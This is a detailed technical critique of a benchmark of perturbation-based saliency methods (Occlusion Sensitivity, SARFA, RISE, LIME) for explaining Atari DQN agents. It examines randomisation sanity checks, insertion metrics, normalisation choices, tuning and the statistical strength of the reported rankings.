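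| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2, 0 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| B | 0, 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.5, 0 | 0.375 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The all-actions score ranks A and B far above C in every draw. The chosen action's score ranks A last in one draw and tied with B for first in the other. With real-valued random weights, the all-actions score also varies between draws, but summing over many actions reduces the variation. For nine actions and normally distributed weights, the score's standard deviation is 47% of its mean.

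This explains the Atari result only if two conditions hold. First, the trained agent's map must also roughly follow the length of d. This is plausible, since large changes in the features usually cause large changes in the Q-values, but the trained output layer could in principle ignore some features. Second, different regions must change the features in different directions. If every region changed them in the same direction and differed only in the amount, the chosen action's map would change only by a common factor, and the sign correction would count even a reversed map as similar.

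The repaired version stops summing over the actions, but it also stops squaring the change. Huber and colleagues did not test a version that squares the change in only the chosen action's Q-value, which would separate the effects of these two changes. Squaring matters even for a single action, because the expected squared change is σ²‖d‖², which still depends on the length of d. Subtracting the average change from every Q-value, which removes the state value, would not fix this, because the expected score would be ½(n − 1)σ²‖d‖², with the same pattern.

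The original map can still be accurate. An agent with a random output layer does respond most strongly where its features change most, and the map shows this correctly. But randomizing that layer leaves the map almost unchanged, so a reader learns little from it about how the trained agent turns features into Q-values. Huber and colleagues consider this layer crucial because it has the greatest influence on the decision.

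### LIME's fixed outlines

LIME did well by SSIM and Spearman correlation and badly only by HOG. Huber and colleagues suspect that LIME's superpixels caused the poor HOG result. The segmentation algorithm works on the screen alone, so all LIME maps of a given state use the same superpixels, however much the agent's weights are randomised. Every pixel in a superpixel has the same score, which produces hard edges at the borders. HOG measures edges, and randomising the weights changes the scores on either side of an edge but leaves the edge in place.

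This explanation is convincing, and it could be tested by measuring the HOG similarity between two maps that give random scores to the superpixels of the same screen, with no agent involved. If the similarity were about as high as in the check, the superpixels alone would account for the result. The calibration with independent random pixels could not show this, because those maps have no shared borders.

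The high HOG value still matters to people who look at the maps. If a superpixel happens to follow a ghost's outline, that outline can appear on the maps of both a trained agent and a random one. Viewers may take the shape as a sign that the agent recognises ghosts, but the segmentation algorithm produces the outlines, and the agent affects only the scores inside them.

### What passing the check establishes

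A map that passes this test depends on the weights, but it may still be wrong. Suppose a bug causes a program to label a correct occlusion map for the action "right" as the explanation for "left". The map would still change when the weights are randomized, so it would pass the test despite explaining the wrong action.

Passing is therefore a minimum requirement. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity, although the test never compares the map with what drives the output. Huber and colleagues did not tune their methods to do well in the check, reasoning that it only identifies methods that do not work at all.

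A related test compares maps for different outputs of the same trained network. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses a version called Random Logit, which measures the SSIM between the explanations for the target class and for another class. Noise Sensitivity would fail an equivalent test that compared actions, because its formula gives the same map for every action.

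### Objections from image classification

The check has drawn much criticism since 2018, almost all of it based on image classifiers. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result can depend on the choice of images. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. A random network may therefore respond to the digit, which the correct map for a trained network also marks. The two maps are then alike even if the saliency method is sound.

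To test this, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network should rely on something that a random one has no reason to single out. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from a particular group of classes. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, now marked only the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they worry that the modified check is too weak to separate methods, because plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass it.

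Their objection also applies to Atari, where many screens show a few small objects on a uniform background. Blurring a uniform area changes nothing, so Noise Sensitivity gives it a score of 0 whatever the agent's weights. This is the lowest possible score, because the changes are squared. If half the screen scores 0 in both maps and the scores in the other half are unrelated, the Spearman correlation is still 0.86. Signed scores largely avoid this because the zeros fall in the middle of the ranking, between the negative and positive changes. This may be another reason the repaired version did better. Two agents trained on the same screens for different rewards would make a good control, because the background would be the same for both.

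Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between two tests. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation did poorly in the randomisation check. But they did better than plain gradients in a second test, where replacing the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 images with blurred patches made the classifier's output fall further.

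A map of random speckle has a covariance of about zero with any other map, so the second factor in the SSIM formula shrinks to C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). The check counts the resulting low similarity as an excellent result, even though the map is useless. Gradient maps of deep networks are often noisy, so their low similarity may partly be due to noise. This weakens the statement by Huber and colleagues that most perturbation methods are comparable to the best gradient methods.

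Among the Atari methods, the noise problem mainly concerns RISE and LIME, which alter the screen at random. With 1,000 masks and p = 0.5, each pixel is visible in about 500 masks, give or take 16. The RISE formula divides by exactly 500, so chance alone shifts a pixel's score by about 3% of the average output. If the average output is 50, the shift is about 1.6, which could easily hide the effect of a small object. This noise lowers the similarity between maps if the program draws new masks for each one, even when the agent hasn't changed, but can raise it if the program reuses the masks, because every map then contains the same noise. Drawing two RISE maps of the same trained agent with different masks would show how large the effect is.

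Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should partly survive randomisation. Their reasoning applies to a DQN. If the three convolutional layers do not respond to the score display, no output layer can use it, whether its weights are learned or random. A faithful map leaves the display dark in both cases, so some similarity is correct, and the least similar map is not necessarily the best.

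They add a theorem similar to the calculation above. If two equally large groups of activations get random weights with mean 0, and one group is at least ten times as strong as the other, their formula gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of contributing more to the next neuron. Strong activations thus tend to dominate both before and after randomisation. They also make an argument about networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. The basic DQN has no skip connections, so this argument does not apply to it, but it would apply to agents with more modern image networks.

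Binder and colleagues conclude from this that the check should be used only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomisation affects the explanation, not to rank the methods that pass. The main Atari finding holds up fairly well under this rule. Noise Sensitivity and its repaired version use the same blur and the same agents, so the large difference between them comes from the scoring. Smaller differences, such as whether SARFA depends slightly more on the weights than Occlusion Sensitivity, should not be interpreted.

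The order of randomisation also limits the conclusions. Once randomising the output layer has lowered the similarity, further drops are weak evidence about the layers below. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied the check to a method that uses random masks, shuffling the weights of four layers from the top down, from the bottom up and one at a time. Shuffling only the fourth layer left a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the original map, while shuffling any one of the other three lowered it to about 0.1. Huber and colleagues randomised only from the output layer down, so their experiment could not show whether any single convolutional layer hardly affects the maps.

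One set of random weights may also behave differently from another. Huber and colleagues report narrow 99% confidence bands, but these describe variation between states, and an unusual set of weights would affect every state tested with it. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather models, used five sets of random weights. It also compared the maps of the trained and random models with the input. The same comparison would be useful for Atari because it shows directly whether a map mostly copies the screen. Results can also vary between networks. According to Binder and colleagues, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that the same methods can perform very differently when the model and task change. The Atari results cover four games but only one network design.

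Hedström and colleagues proposed two changes to the check in 2024. One averages the results over slightly noisy copies of the input, as *Unifying VXAI* reports, to make the explanations more stable. The other avoids the cost of going through the network layer by layer. *REPEAT* (2024) describes how it compares the complexity of a map from the trained network with that of a map from a completely random one, and counts a large rise as good. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* gives the formula as

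(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

where ξ is the entropy of the map's histogram, a measure of how evenly the pixels are spread over the possible scores.

The version that needs less compute suits Atari agents less well, because a histogram counts how many pixels have each score and ignores where they are. If the trained agent's map has one bright spot on the ball and the random agent's map has an identical spot on the score display, the two histograms are the same and the result is 0, even though the maps highlight different parts of the screen. Spearman correlation and SSIM would detect the difference.

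## How can a map be scored by uncovering pixels?

Insertion and deletion metrics test whether a map ranks the right pixels highest, which a map can fail to do even if it changes along with the agent's weights. If the top pixels drive the agent's output, showing the agent only those pixels should restore most of the output (insertion), and hiding only those pixels should remove most of it (deletion). *RISE* (2018) introduced the random-mask method of the same name and proposed both metrics for image classifiers.

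### Deletion and insertion

Deletion starts with the original picture and hides its pixels step by step, from the most to the least important according to the map. The experimenters record the model's output after each step and plot it as a curve. The output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts with a fully hidden picture and uncovers the pixels in the same order. The output should rise quickly, so a large area is good.

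Suppose experimenters uncover a screen in three equal steps and express the Q-value as a fraction of its value on the full screen. With one map they measure 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and with another 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0. If straight lines join the points and the horizontal axis runs from 0 (nothing visible) to 1 (everything visible), the areas are

(0.5 + 0.85 + 0.95)/3 ≈ 0.77

(0.25 + 0.35 + 0.7)/3 ≈ 0.43

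Each number in brackets is the average height of the curve during one step. Both curves start and end at the same values, because the fully hidden and fully visible screens don't depend on the map. Some definitions differ slightly. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) averages the outputs after each step, which would give 0.90 and 0.57. The difference between the maps is 0.33 with both definitions.

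If every part of the screen adds a fixed amount to the Q-value, deletion and insertion rank maps in the same order. The first map would then have a deletion curve of 1.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, with an area of 0.43, and the second map's curve would have an area of 0.77.

The two metrics can disagree when parts of the screen interact. In the earlier example, the Q-value of going left is 2 as long as at least one of two dots is visible. Insertion reaches 2 with the first dot, so the second dot's rank doesn't affect the insertion score. Under deletion, the Q-value falls only once both dots are gone, so a map with both dots at the top scores better than one that puts the second dot last, behind a piece of wall. If the agent needs both dots, the second dot's rank affects the insertion score but not the deletion score.

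This disagreement also occurs in practice. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested such metrics on a classifier of small photographs. They replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each picture, starting with either the most or the least relevant. Replacing the least relevant pixels first produces the same pictures as insertion, in reverse order, so this test covers the last tenth of an insertion curve. The saliency methods ranked in opposite ways under the two orders. With the least relevant pixels first, even an edge detector got one of the best scores.

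Huber and colleagues nevertheless use only insertion, because they feel that deletion is too similar to how perturbation methods create their maps. For example, if Occlusion Sensitivity uses a black square of one pixel, its top-ranked pixel is the one whose blackening lowers the Q-value most. If deletion also blackens one pixel at a time, its first step therefore produces the largest drop that blackening any single pixel can cause. But insertion from a black screen has some of the same overlap. Its last step uncovers the lowest-ranked pixel on an otherwise complete screen, so the Q-value changes by exactly that pixel's occlusion score. The overlap is smaller in the middle of the curve, where large parts of the screen are missing.

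*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion because it tests images close to the original, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it. For classifiers, *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) reports that unfamiliar images make the rankings from both metrics less reliable. *Making Sense of Dependence* also finds that spread-out maps do better under insertion and sharp ones under deletion, which is how it explains RISE's good insertion results. Leaving out deletion may therefore have helped RISE in the Atari comparison.

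### Four scores for one map

An 84 × 84 Atari screen has 7,056 pixels. Huber and colleagues uncover 84 of them per step, about 1.2% of the screen, so uncovering the whole screen takes 84 steps. They uncover tied pixels within a LIME superpixel in random order. The order within a step never affects the result, so a three-pixel ball counts the same whether the map ranks it first or around 80th.

The hidden screen is either entirely black or filled with random brightness values between 0 and 1. Huber and colleagues use both because Tomsett and colleagues found that the choice of replacement strongly affects such metrics. At each step they record either the Q-value of the action the map explains or its advantage, which makes four scores across the two starting screens.

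The Q-value score is meant to measure how well a map finds features relevant to the state value, but it also includes the advantage, because the Q-value is the average over all actions plus the advantage. In the Pac-Man example from the beginning, uncovering the dots on the left raises the Q-value of going left from 0.5 to 2. Of this rise of 1.5, 0.5 comes from the average and 1 from the advantage. Uncovering the score display also raises the Q-value by 1.5, all of it from the average. A map can therefore score well by finding features that matter only for the choice of action. Recording the average Q-value at each step would have avoided this.

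In practice, the advantage may contribute little to this score. For Pac-Man, the standard deviation of the insertion areas across states was at least 5.16 for raw Q-values and at most 1.42 for advantages, which suggests that most of the variation in the Q-values comes from the state value.

Both outputs have another property that matters for reading the scores: they can go down as more of the screen appears. Imagine a screen with some dots, a ghost and a piece of wall. The Q-value is 0 when everything is hidden. The dots add 3, the ghost subtracts 1 and the wall has no effect, so the full screen is worth 2. Dividing by 2 gives these curves:

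| Order of uncovering | Curve | Area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dots, ghost, wall | 0, 1.5, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| Dots, wall, ghost | 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 1.17 |

The map that ranks the ghost below the wall scores higher, even though the ghost matters to this agent and the wall doesn't. The best-scoring map puts features that raise the output first and features that lower it last. Occlusion Sensitivity produces this order because its scores can be positive or negative. Noise Sensitivity squares the changes, so it would rank the ghost above the wall. That ranking is correct if the map is supposed to show everything the agent uses, but it lowers the map's score here.

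### Choosing a normalisation

Q-values differ so much between Pac-Man states that, without normalisation, the high-value states would dominate the average area. Huber and colleagues first tried to make every curve run from 0 to 1:

f(x) = (x − b)/(t − b)

Here x is the output at the current step, b the output for the fully hidden screen and t the output for the original screen. The formula fails if the agent gives the hidden screen a higher Q-value than the original. For example, if b is 5 and t is 4, uncovering pixels that raise the Q-value to 6 gives (6 − 5)/(4 − 5) = −1, while uncovering pixels that lower it to 4.5 gives +0.5. This turns the curve upside down, so the map loses points when the pixels it highlights raise the Q-value.

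The alternative was to divide by t alone. The same curve then starts at 1.25, rises to 1.5 and ends at 1. As long as t is positive, the divided curve rises and falls where the original does.

To choose between these options, they drew maps with 28 variants of Occlusion Sensitivity, using squares of 4 to 10 pixels, grey or black, with and without a softmax step. For each variant they calculated the insertion area for 1,000 Pac-Man states and both starting screens, and then the standard deviation of these 2,000 areas. The lowest and highest standard deviations among the 28 variants were:

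| Output | No normalisation | Divided by t | Rescaled from 0 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-value | 5.16 to 10.17 | 1.14 to 2.06 | 10.33 to 48.56 |
| Advantage | 0.84 to 1.42 | 1.99 to 3.78 | 9.45 to 165.20 |

They chose the option with the lowest values in each row, so they divide Q-values by t and leave advantages as they are. They attribute the large spread in the last column to inverted curves, but inversion alone only changes the sign. A spread of 165 requires very large numbers, which arise when b and t are almost equal. With b = 3.99 and t = 4, for example, a Q-value of 6 becomes 201. Dividing the advantage by t causes a milder version of this problem, because the best action's advantage is close to 0 whenever all actions are about equally good.

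A low standard deviation is a weak reason for choosing a normalisation, because dividing every score by 100 would make the standard deviation a hundred times smaller without changing the ranking of any two maps. Huber and colleagues take the criterion from Tomsett and colleagues, who propose variance as an initial check. But Tomsett and colleagues add that high variance may be acceptable, since some images are harder to explain than others, and that a more informative check is whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order from image to image. They measure this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. Their highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Huber and colleagues report no alpha for the Atari states.

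A better argument for dividing Q-values by t is that it keeps a few high-value states from determining the result. But it also makes the average depend heavily on low-value states. If uncovering some pixels raises the Q-value by 1, the curve rises by 1 in a state where t is 1 but by only 0.02 where t is 50.

Huber and colleagues don't state how they scale the horizontal axis. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) uses the fraction of pixels, so the axis is one unit wide, and the Atari results fit that scaling. The average Q-value areas for Space Invaders with a black start are between 0.56 and 1.11, about what to expect from curves that end at 1. Adding up the 84 steps instead would give values in the dozens. An area of 1 still means different things for the two outputs, because the Q-value areas are multiples of t and the advantage areas are in units of (scaled)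 game reward.

### Tuning on ten states

Perturbation methods have settings such as patch size or number of masks, and a comparison is unfair if one method has good settings and another has bad ones. Huber and colleagues therefore tested 4,918 combinations of settings. For each combination, they averaged the areas for the black and random starts, separately for the Q-value and the advantage. They standardised the two averages by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then added them. A combination that is two standard deviations above the mean for the Q-value and half a standard deviation below it for the advantage gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Since the Q-value contains the advantage, the advantage counts for somewhat more than half of this sum.

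Running all these combinations on 1,000 states would have taken too long, so Huber and colleagues looked for ten states that would give similar results. They compared 22 sets of ten states, with ten sets chosen at random and twelve by versions of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, Amir and Amir's 2018 algorithm for summarising an agent's behaviour. By their description, the algorithm assigns each state an importance for the agent's strategy and picks the most important states that aren't too similar to each other. Huber and colleagues ranked the 28 Occlusion variants on each set and compared the result with the ranking on all 1,000 Pac-Man states.

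The best set came from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Its Spearman correlation with the full ranking was 0.96 for the advantage and 0.95 for the Q-value. Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the variants pair by pair, was 0.85 and 0.81. The 28 variants form 378 pairs, so (ignoring ties) the ranking from the ten states reversed about 28 pairs for the advantage and about 36 for the Q-value. When the algorithm allowed similar states, its sets did worse than the random ones.

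These correlations are probably somewhat too high, because they were computed on the same 28 variants used to pick this set as the best of 22. They also cover only one method and one game, with squares of at least 4 × 4 pixels. Huber and colleagues then used the ten states to tune RISE, LIME, SARFA and much smaller squares. The ten states apparently all came from Pac-Man, but the settings were the same for all four games.

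The methods also had very different numbers of settings to choose from. Noise Sensitivity had ten, one for each radius from 1 to 10, while the ranges that Huber and colleagues list for RISE give more than 2,000 combinations. When settings are compared on ten states, the best of 2,000 is more likely than the best of ten to have scored well partly by luck, but it is also more likely to suit the metric.

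### What the three-second limit excluded

Huber and colleagues didn't use the top-scoring settings. They took the best ones that needed no more than three seconds per map on their graphics card, to keep the methods comparable and the final experiment short. The table shows what each method lost:

| Method | Best setting found | Score | Seconds | Setting used | Score | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
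| Occlusion Sensitivity | 1 × 1, black | 6.76 | 10.94 | 2 × 2, black | 2.33 | 2.80 |
| SARFA | Radius 1, black | 7.03 | 12.05 | Radius 2, black | 1.46 | 3.00 |
| Noise Sensitivity | Radius 2 | 3.08 | 5.79 | Radius 3 | 0.94 | 2.62 |
| RISE | 3,000 masks | 3.21 | 5.09 | 1,000 masks | 2.66 | 1.54 |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb | 3,000 samples | 4.35 | 10.73 | 1,000 samples | 2.55 | 1.71 |
| LIME, Quickshift | 3,000 samples | 6.24 | 11.38 | 1,500 samples | 4.23 | 2.75 |
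| LIME, SLIC | 3,000 samples | 3.99 | 3.13 | 2,000 samples | 3.86 | 2.08 |

Felzenszwalb and Quickshift are alternatives to the segmentation algorithm SLIC.

Scores can't be compared between methods, such as SARFA and Noise Sensitivity, because Huber and colleagues appear to have standardised each method separately. Their footnote on the standardisation doesn't specify which settings went into the mean and standard deviation, but the scores they list for all ten Noise Sensitivity radii add up to exactly 0.00. This is what happens if each method is standardised separately, and it would be a strange coincidence otherwise. A SARFA score of 7.03 therefore means that the setting is far above the average SARFA setting.

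Scores can be compared within a method, and they show that the time limit excluded some much better settings. All four one-pixel versions of Occlusion Sensitivity, including the grey ones, scored higher than the 2 × 2 black squares used in the final comparison. SARFA's score dropped from 7.03 to 1.46, while LIME with SLIC lost almost nothing. The final ranking therefore describes how well the methods do in about three seconds on one machine, and it might differ without a limit.

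The limit makes sense for producing maps for many frames, but someone investigating a single strange decision can easily wait 11 seconds. The limit also wasn't strictly necessary for the insertion test, because the 4,000 maps for the four games would have taken about 12 hours at 10.94 seconds each. The parameter-randomisation check, with 24,000 maps per method, would have taken about three days.

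### A "ground truth" made from the metric

Huber and colleagues call the ranking of the 28 Occlusion variants on all 1,000 states a "ground truth", and they are right to use quotation marks, because this ranking comes from the same insertion metric as the ranking on ten states, only with more data. The correlation of 0.96 between the two rankings shows that ten states are nearly enough to predict the metric's results on 1,000, but not that the top variant is the most faithful. If the metric favors maps that rank ghosts below walls, it does so on both ten and 1,000 states, so the two rankings can correlate highly while sharing the same error.

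Tomsett and colleagues call this the difference between reliability and validity. A valid metric has to give consistent results, but a metric with consistent results may be measuring something else. Testing a metric's validity would require the correct saliency maps. Tomsett and colleagues tried to obtain some by generating images according to fixed rules, but this only worked with very simple models, and the results didn't carry over to more complex ones.

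*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) defines an ideal explanation as one that is optimal on ten such metrics at once, including insertion and deletion, and says that it provides a ground truth from a theoretical perspective. The proof assumes that such an explanation exists. This requires scoring each feature so that removing a group with a higher total score always has at least as large an effect as removing a group with a lower one.

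Pixel scores cannot always rank groups of pixels by how much removing them affects an agent. Suppose an agent sees four dots, and its Q-value falls only if both left dots (L1 and L2) or both right dots (R1 and R2) disappear. Removing L1 and L2 has a larger effect than removing L2 and R2, so L1 must score higher than R2. But removing R1 and R2 has a larger effect than removing L1 and R1, so R2 must score higher than L1. No set of scores satisfies both conditions, even though the agent's rule is simple and completely known.

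## Which method scores best, and why does the ranking change?

No method scored best throughout. Huber and colleagues generated maps for 1,000 states of each game and calculated all four insertion scores for every map. As a baseline, they did the same with maps of random numbers. The table shows the average area under the insertion curve, with the best value in each row in bold. The LIME column shows the best result from the three LIME variants in each row, which slightly favours LIME.

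| Game | Output, starting screen | Occlusion | Noise | SARFA | RISE | Best LIME | Random maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pac-Man | Q-value, black | **3.08** | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| | Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | **1.70** | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| | Q-value, random | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | **1.10** | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| | Advantage, random | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | **−0.01** | −0.36 | −0.22 |
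| Breakout | Q-value, black | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | **7.48** | 2.13 |
| | Advantage, black | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | **0.71** | 0.07 |
| | Q-value, random | −0.72 | −1.01 | −3.19 | −0.97 | **−0.48** | −2.21 |
| | Advantage, random | −0.42 | −1.52 | −0.92 | **0.85** | −0.05 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | Q-value, black | **5.65** | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| | Advantage, black | 0.59 | 0.20 | **1.22** | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
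| | Q-value, random | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.73 | **0.92** | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| | Advantage, random | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.24 | **0.40** |
| Space Invaders | Q-value, black | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | **1.11** | 0.56 |
| | Advantage, black | 0.28 | 0.26 | **0.59** | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| | Q-value, random | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.80 | **−0.39** | −0.81 | −1.10 |
| | Advantage, random | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.87 | **0.89** |

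When the test started from a black image, Occlusion Sensitivity came first on Q-values in Pac-Man and Frostbite, and SARFA came first on the advantage in every game except Breakout. This is unsurprising because Occlusion Sensitivity's score includes the state value, while SARFA's excludes it. LIME did best in three of the four Breakout tests. Noise Sensitivity never came first, even though Greydanus and colleagues designed it for Atari agents.

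RISE was the most consistent method. It beat the random maps in 14 of the 16 tests, while the other methods beat them in between 8 (SARFA) and 11. However, RISE came first in only 5 tests, all with a random start.

The random start caused most of these defeats. Counting the LIME variants separately, seven methods and eight tests give 56 comparisons with random maps for each starting screen. The methods won 54 with a black start but only 21 with a random start. When Huber and colleagues measured the advantage with a random start in Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random maps beat all seven methods. It seems more likely that the random-start test is bad at detecting what the methods' maps show than that none of them shows what mattered for the choice of action in these games, since all seven methods beat random maps on the advantage with a black start.

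### How large a lead means something

The random maps scored highest on the Frostbite test, with an average of 0.40 against 0.38 for Noise Sensitivity. Both averages have a standard deviation of 1.2 across states. If the 1,000 states were independent, the standard error of each average (its typical error from the choice of states) would be 1.2/√1000 ≈ 0.04, and the standard error of the difference would be about 0.05. The lead of 0.02 is smaller than that, so it is not evidence that the random maps are better.

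Some of the more prominent results are also uncertain by this calculation. Occlusion Sensitivity beat the best LIME variant on Pac-Man Q-values by 3.08 to 2.83, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 5.3, so its lead is only 1.3 standard errors. SARFA's lead over Occlusion Sensitivity on the Pac-Man advantage (1.70 to 1.23, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.6) is about eight standard errors, which makes it much more reliable.

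These figures are rough. All methods explained the same states, so a proper test would use the difference between two methods in each state, which can't be recovered from the published averages. The states also come from continuous play, where neighbouring screens look nearly alike. If 1,000 such states held only as much information as 50 independent ones, every standard error would be 4.5 times as large, and SARFA's lead would shrink to just under two standard errors.

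Huber and colleagues also trained only one agent per game, a limitation that testing more states would not fix. A second Pac-Man agent trained from different random initial weights might use the screen differently, and the standard deviations across states don't measure that variation.

### Swapping black for grey

The most telling comparison came from a follow-up experiment. Huber and colleagues suspected that the poor results with a random start depended on what the methods put in place of the hidden pixels. They therefore repeated the test with grey squares for Occlusion Sensitivity and blurred circles for SARFA, and left all other settings alone. In Pac-Man this gave:

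| Map | Q-value, black start | Q-value, random start | Advantage, black start | Advantage, random start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion, black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random maps | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

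Changing the colour of its 2 × 2 square to grey moved Occlusion Sensitivity from first place to below the random maps on Q-values with a black start. With a random start, the same change moved it up to first place from below the random maps. Grey squares also raised its random-start Q-value score in Frostbite from 0.56 to 3.54, but made little difference to that score in Breakout.

An empty corridor helps explain this. With a black start, uncovering the corridor changes nothing because it is already black, so a good map ranks it low, as maps made with black squares do. With a random start, the corridor is full of noise, and uncovering it removes bright specks that the agent may treat as walls or enemies, so a good map ranks it higher. Grey squares resemble this noise because random values between 0 and 1 average 0.5, which is medium grey (for an 8 × 8 block of pixels, the average is 0.5,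 give or take 0.04). A grey square in the corridor therefore shows roughly what happens when the corridor isn't empty. Blurring can work in a similar way. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021), an earlier version of the study, notes that Pac-Man's walls are grey in the agent's input, so blurred areas also come out mostly grey.

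Such a test may mainly show whether a saliency method and the metric hide pixels in the same way. Using two starting screens helps by exposing this problem. Huber and colleagues averaged the results from both screens when they tuned the settings, but that doesn't solve the problem, because the tuned maps still did well with only one of them.

The scoring rule also has some effect of its own. Huber and colleagues write that, with a black start, both modified methods fell to about the level of random maps. This holds for grey Occlusion Sensitivity, but blurred SARFA still scored 0.44 on the advantage in Space Invaders, against 0.13 for random maps and 0.29 for the best method other than SARFA. So the way SARFA combines the outputs is useful there even when the alteration doesn't match the test.

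Tomsett and colleagues had already found, using a classifier of small photographs, that the ranking changes with the colours used to replace pixels. When they replaced the most relevant pixels with the average colour, the method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness scored best. When they used random colours, SHAP, which divides the output among the pixels, scored best. For a single saliency method, individual images' scores under the two replacements had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.77.

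Tomsett and colleagues also tried a metric called faithfulness, which hides one pixel at a time and correlates the effect with the pixel's score on the map. This metric and one that hides the most relevant pixels in sequence are both supposed to measure fidelity, so they should agree, but the correlation between them was between 0 and 0.34 for the four saliency methods. They say that their results, from one network and one dataset, only illustrate that such metrics can be unreliable. They recommend using several metrics and looking for the reasons when the metrics disagree.

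### The narrower questions

Huber and colleagues conclude that no method can identify in general which part of the screen was most relevant to a decision. Each method measures something narrower, which depends on how it alters the screen and on whether its score reflects the state value or the choice of action. In Pac-Man, painting over an object in black effectively deletes it. SARFA with black circles therefore shows which objects affected the choice of action by their presence, while Occlusion Sensitivity with black squares shows which objects affected the agent's estimate of the state value.

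Huber and colleagues give the score display in Pac-Man as an example. None of the SARFA maps they looked at marked it as relevant, while maps from all the other methods frequently did. Both kinds of map can be right, because the score helps to judge the situation but not to choose a move. But this example is based on looking at maps and on the rules of the game, and the researchers did not check separately whether this agent ignores the score when it chooses a move.

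They advise researchers to decide on the question first and then choose the method and settings to fit. This is sensible, but it makes the benchmark less useful for choosing a method. Someone who wants to know which objects mattered because they were present already has a reason to use black patches in a game with a black background, whatever the insertion scores are. The benchmark is more informative about choices that the question doesn't settle, such as patch size or whether to use LIME or Occlusion Sensitivity.

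### Screens the agent never saw

A more basic objection applies to insertion, whatever replaces the hidden pixels. The agent trained on complete screens, so its training did not determine how it should respond to a screen that is half black or half noise. If its Q-value changes as the pixels appear, the cause may be the uncovered objects or how much the screen differs from those it trained on.

The Atari results show signs of this problem. In all four games the score can only go up, so the true future reward is never negative. Yet the average Q-value areas for Breakout with a random start are all negative, down to −3.19 for SARFA. Huber and colleagues explain that some agents assign strongly negative values to fully hidden screens. These values are not meaningful estimates of future reward.

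Very high scores are suspicious too. Huber and colleagues divide the Q-values by the value of the full screen, so a map that restored the output at once and kept it there would score about 1. Occlusion Sensitivity's 5.65 in Frostbite means that, averaged over the whole curve and all states, the agent's Q-value for a partly hidden screen was more than five times its Q-value for the full screen. Some of this excess has innocent causes, since hiding an enemy should raise the Q-value and dividing by a small value exaggerates any change. But part of it may come from unnatural images that happen to produce high Q-values, which also raise the map's score.

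Unfamiliar pictures can greatly distort such a test, as *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed for photographs. A classifier correctly identified 76.68% of intact pictures, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information, and more than four fifths of the original fall occurred because the first network had not been trained on such pictures.

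Comparing a saliency map with random maps only partly rules out the possibility that it scores well because partly hidden screens are unfamiliar to the agent. Random maps also produce unfamiliar screens, but they uncover scattered pixels, whereas a RISE map uncovers smooth patches, so the screens may not be equally strange. A random map made of smooth patches would be a better control for RISE, but Huber and colleagues did not include one.

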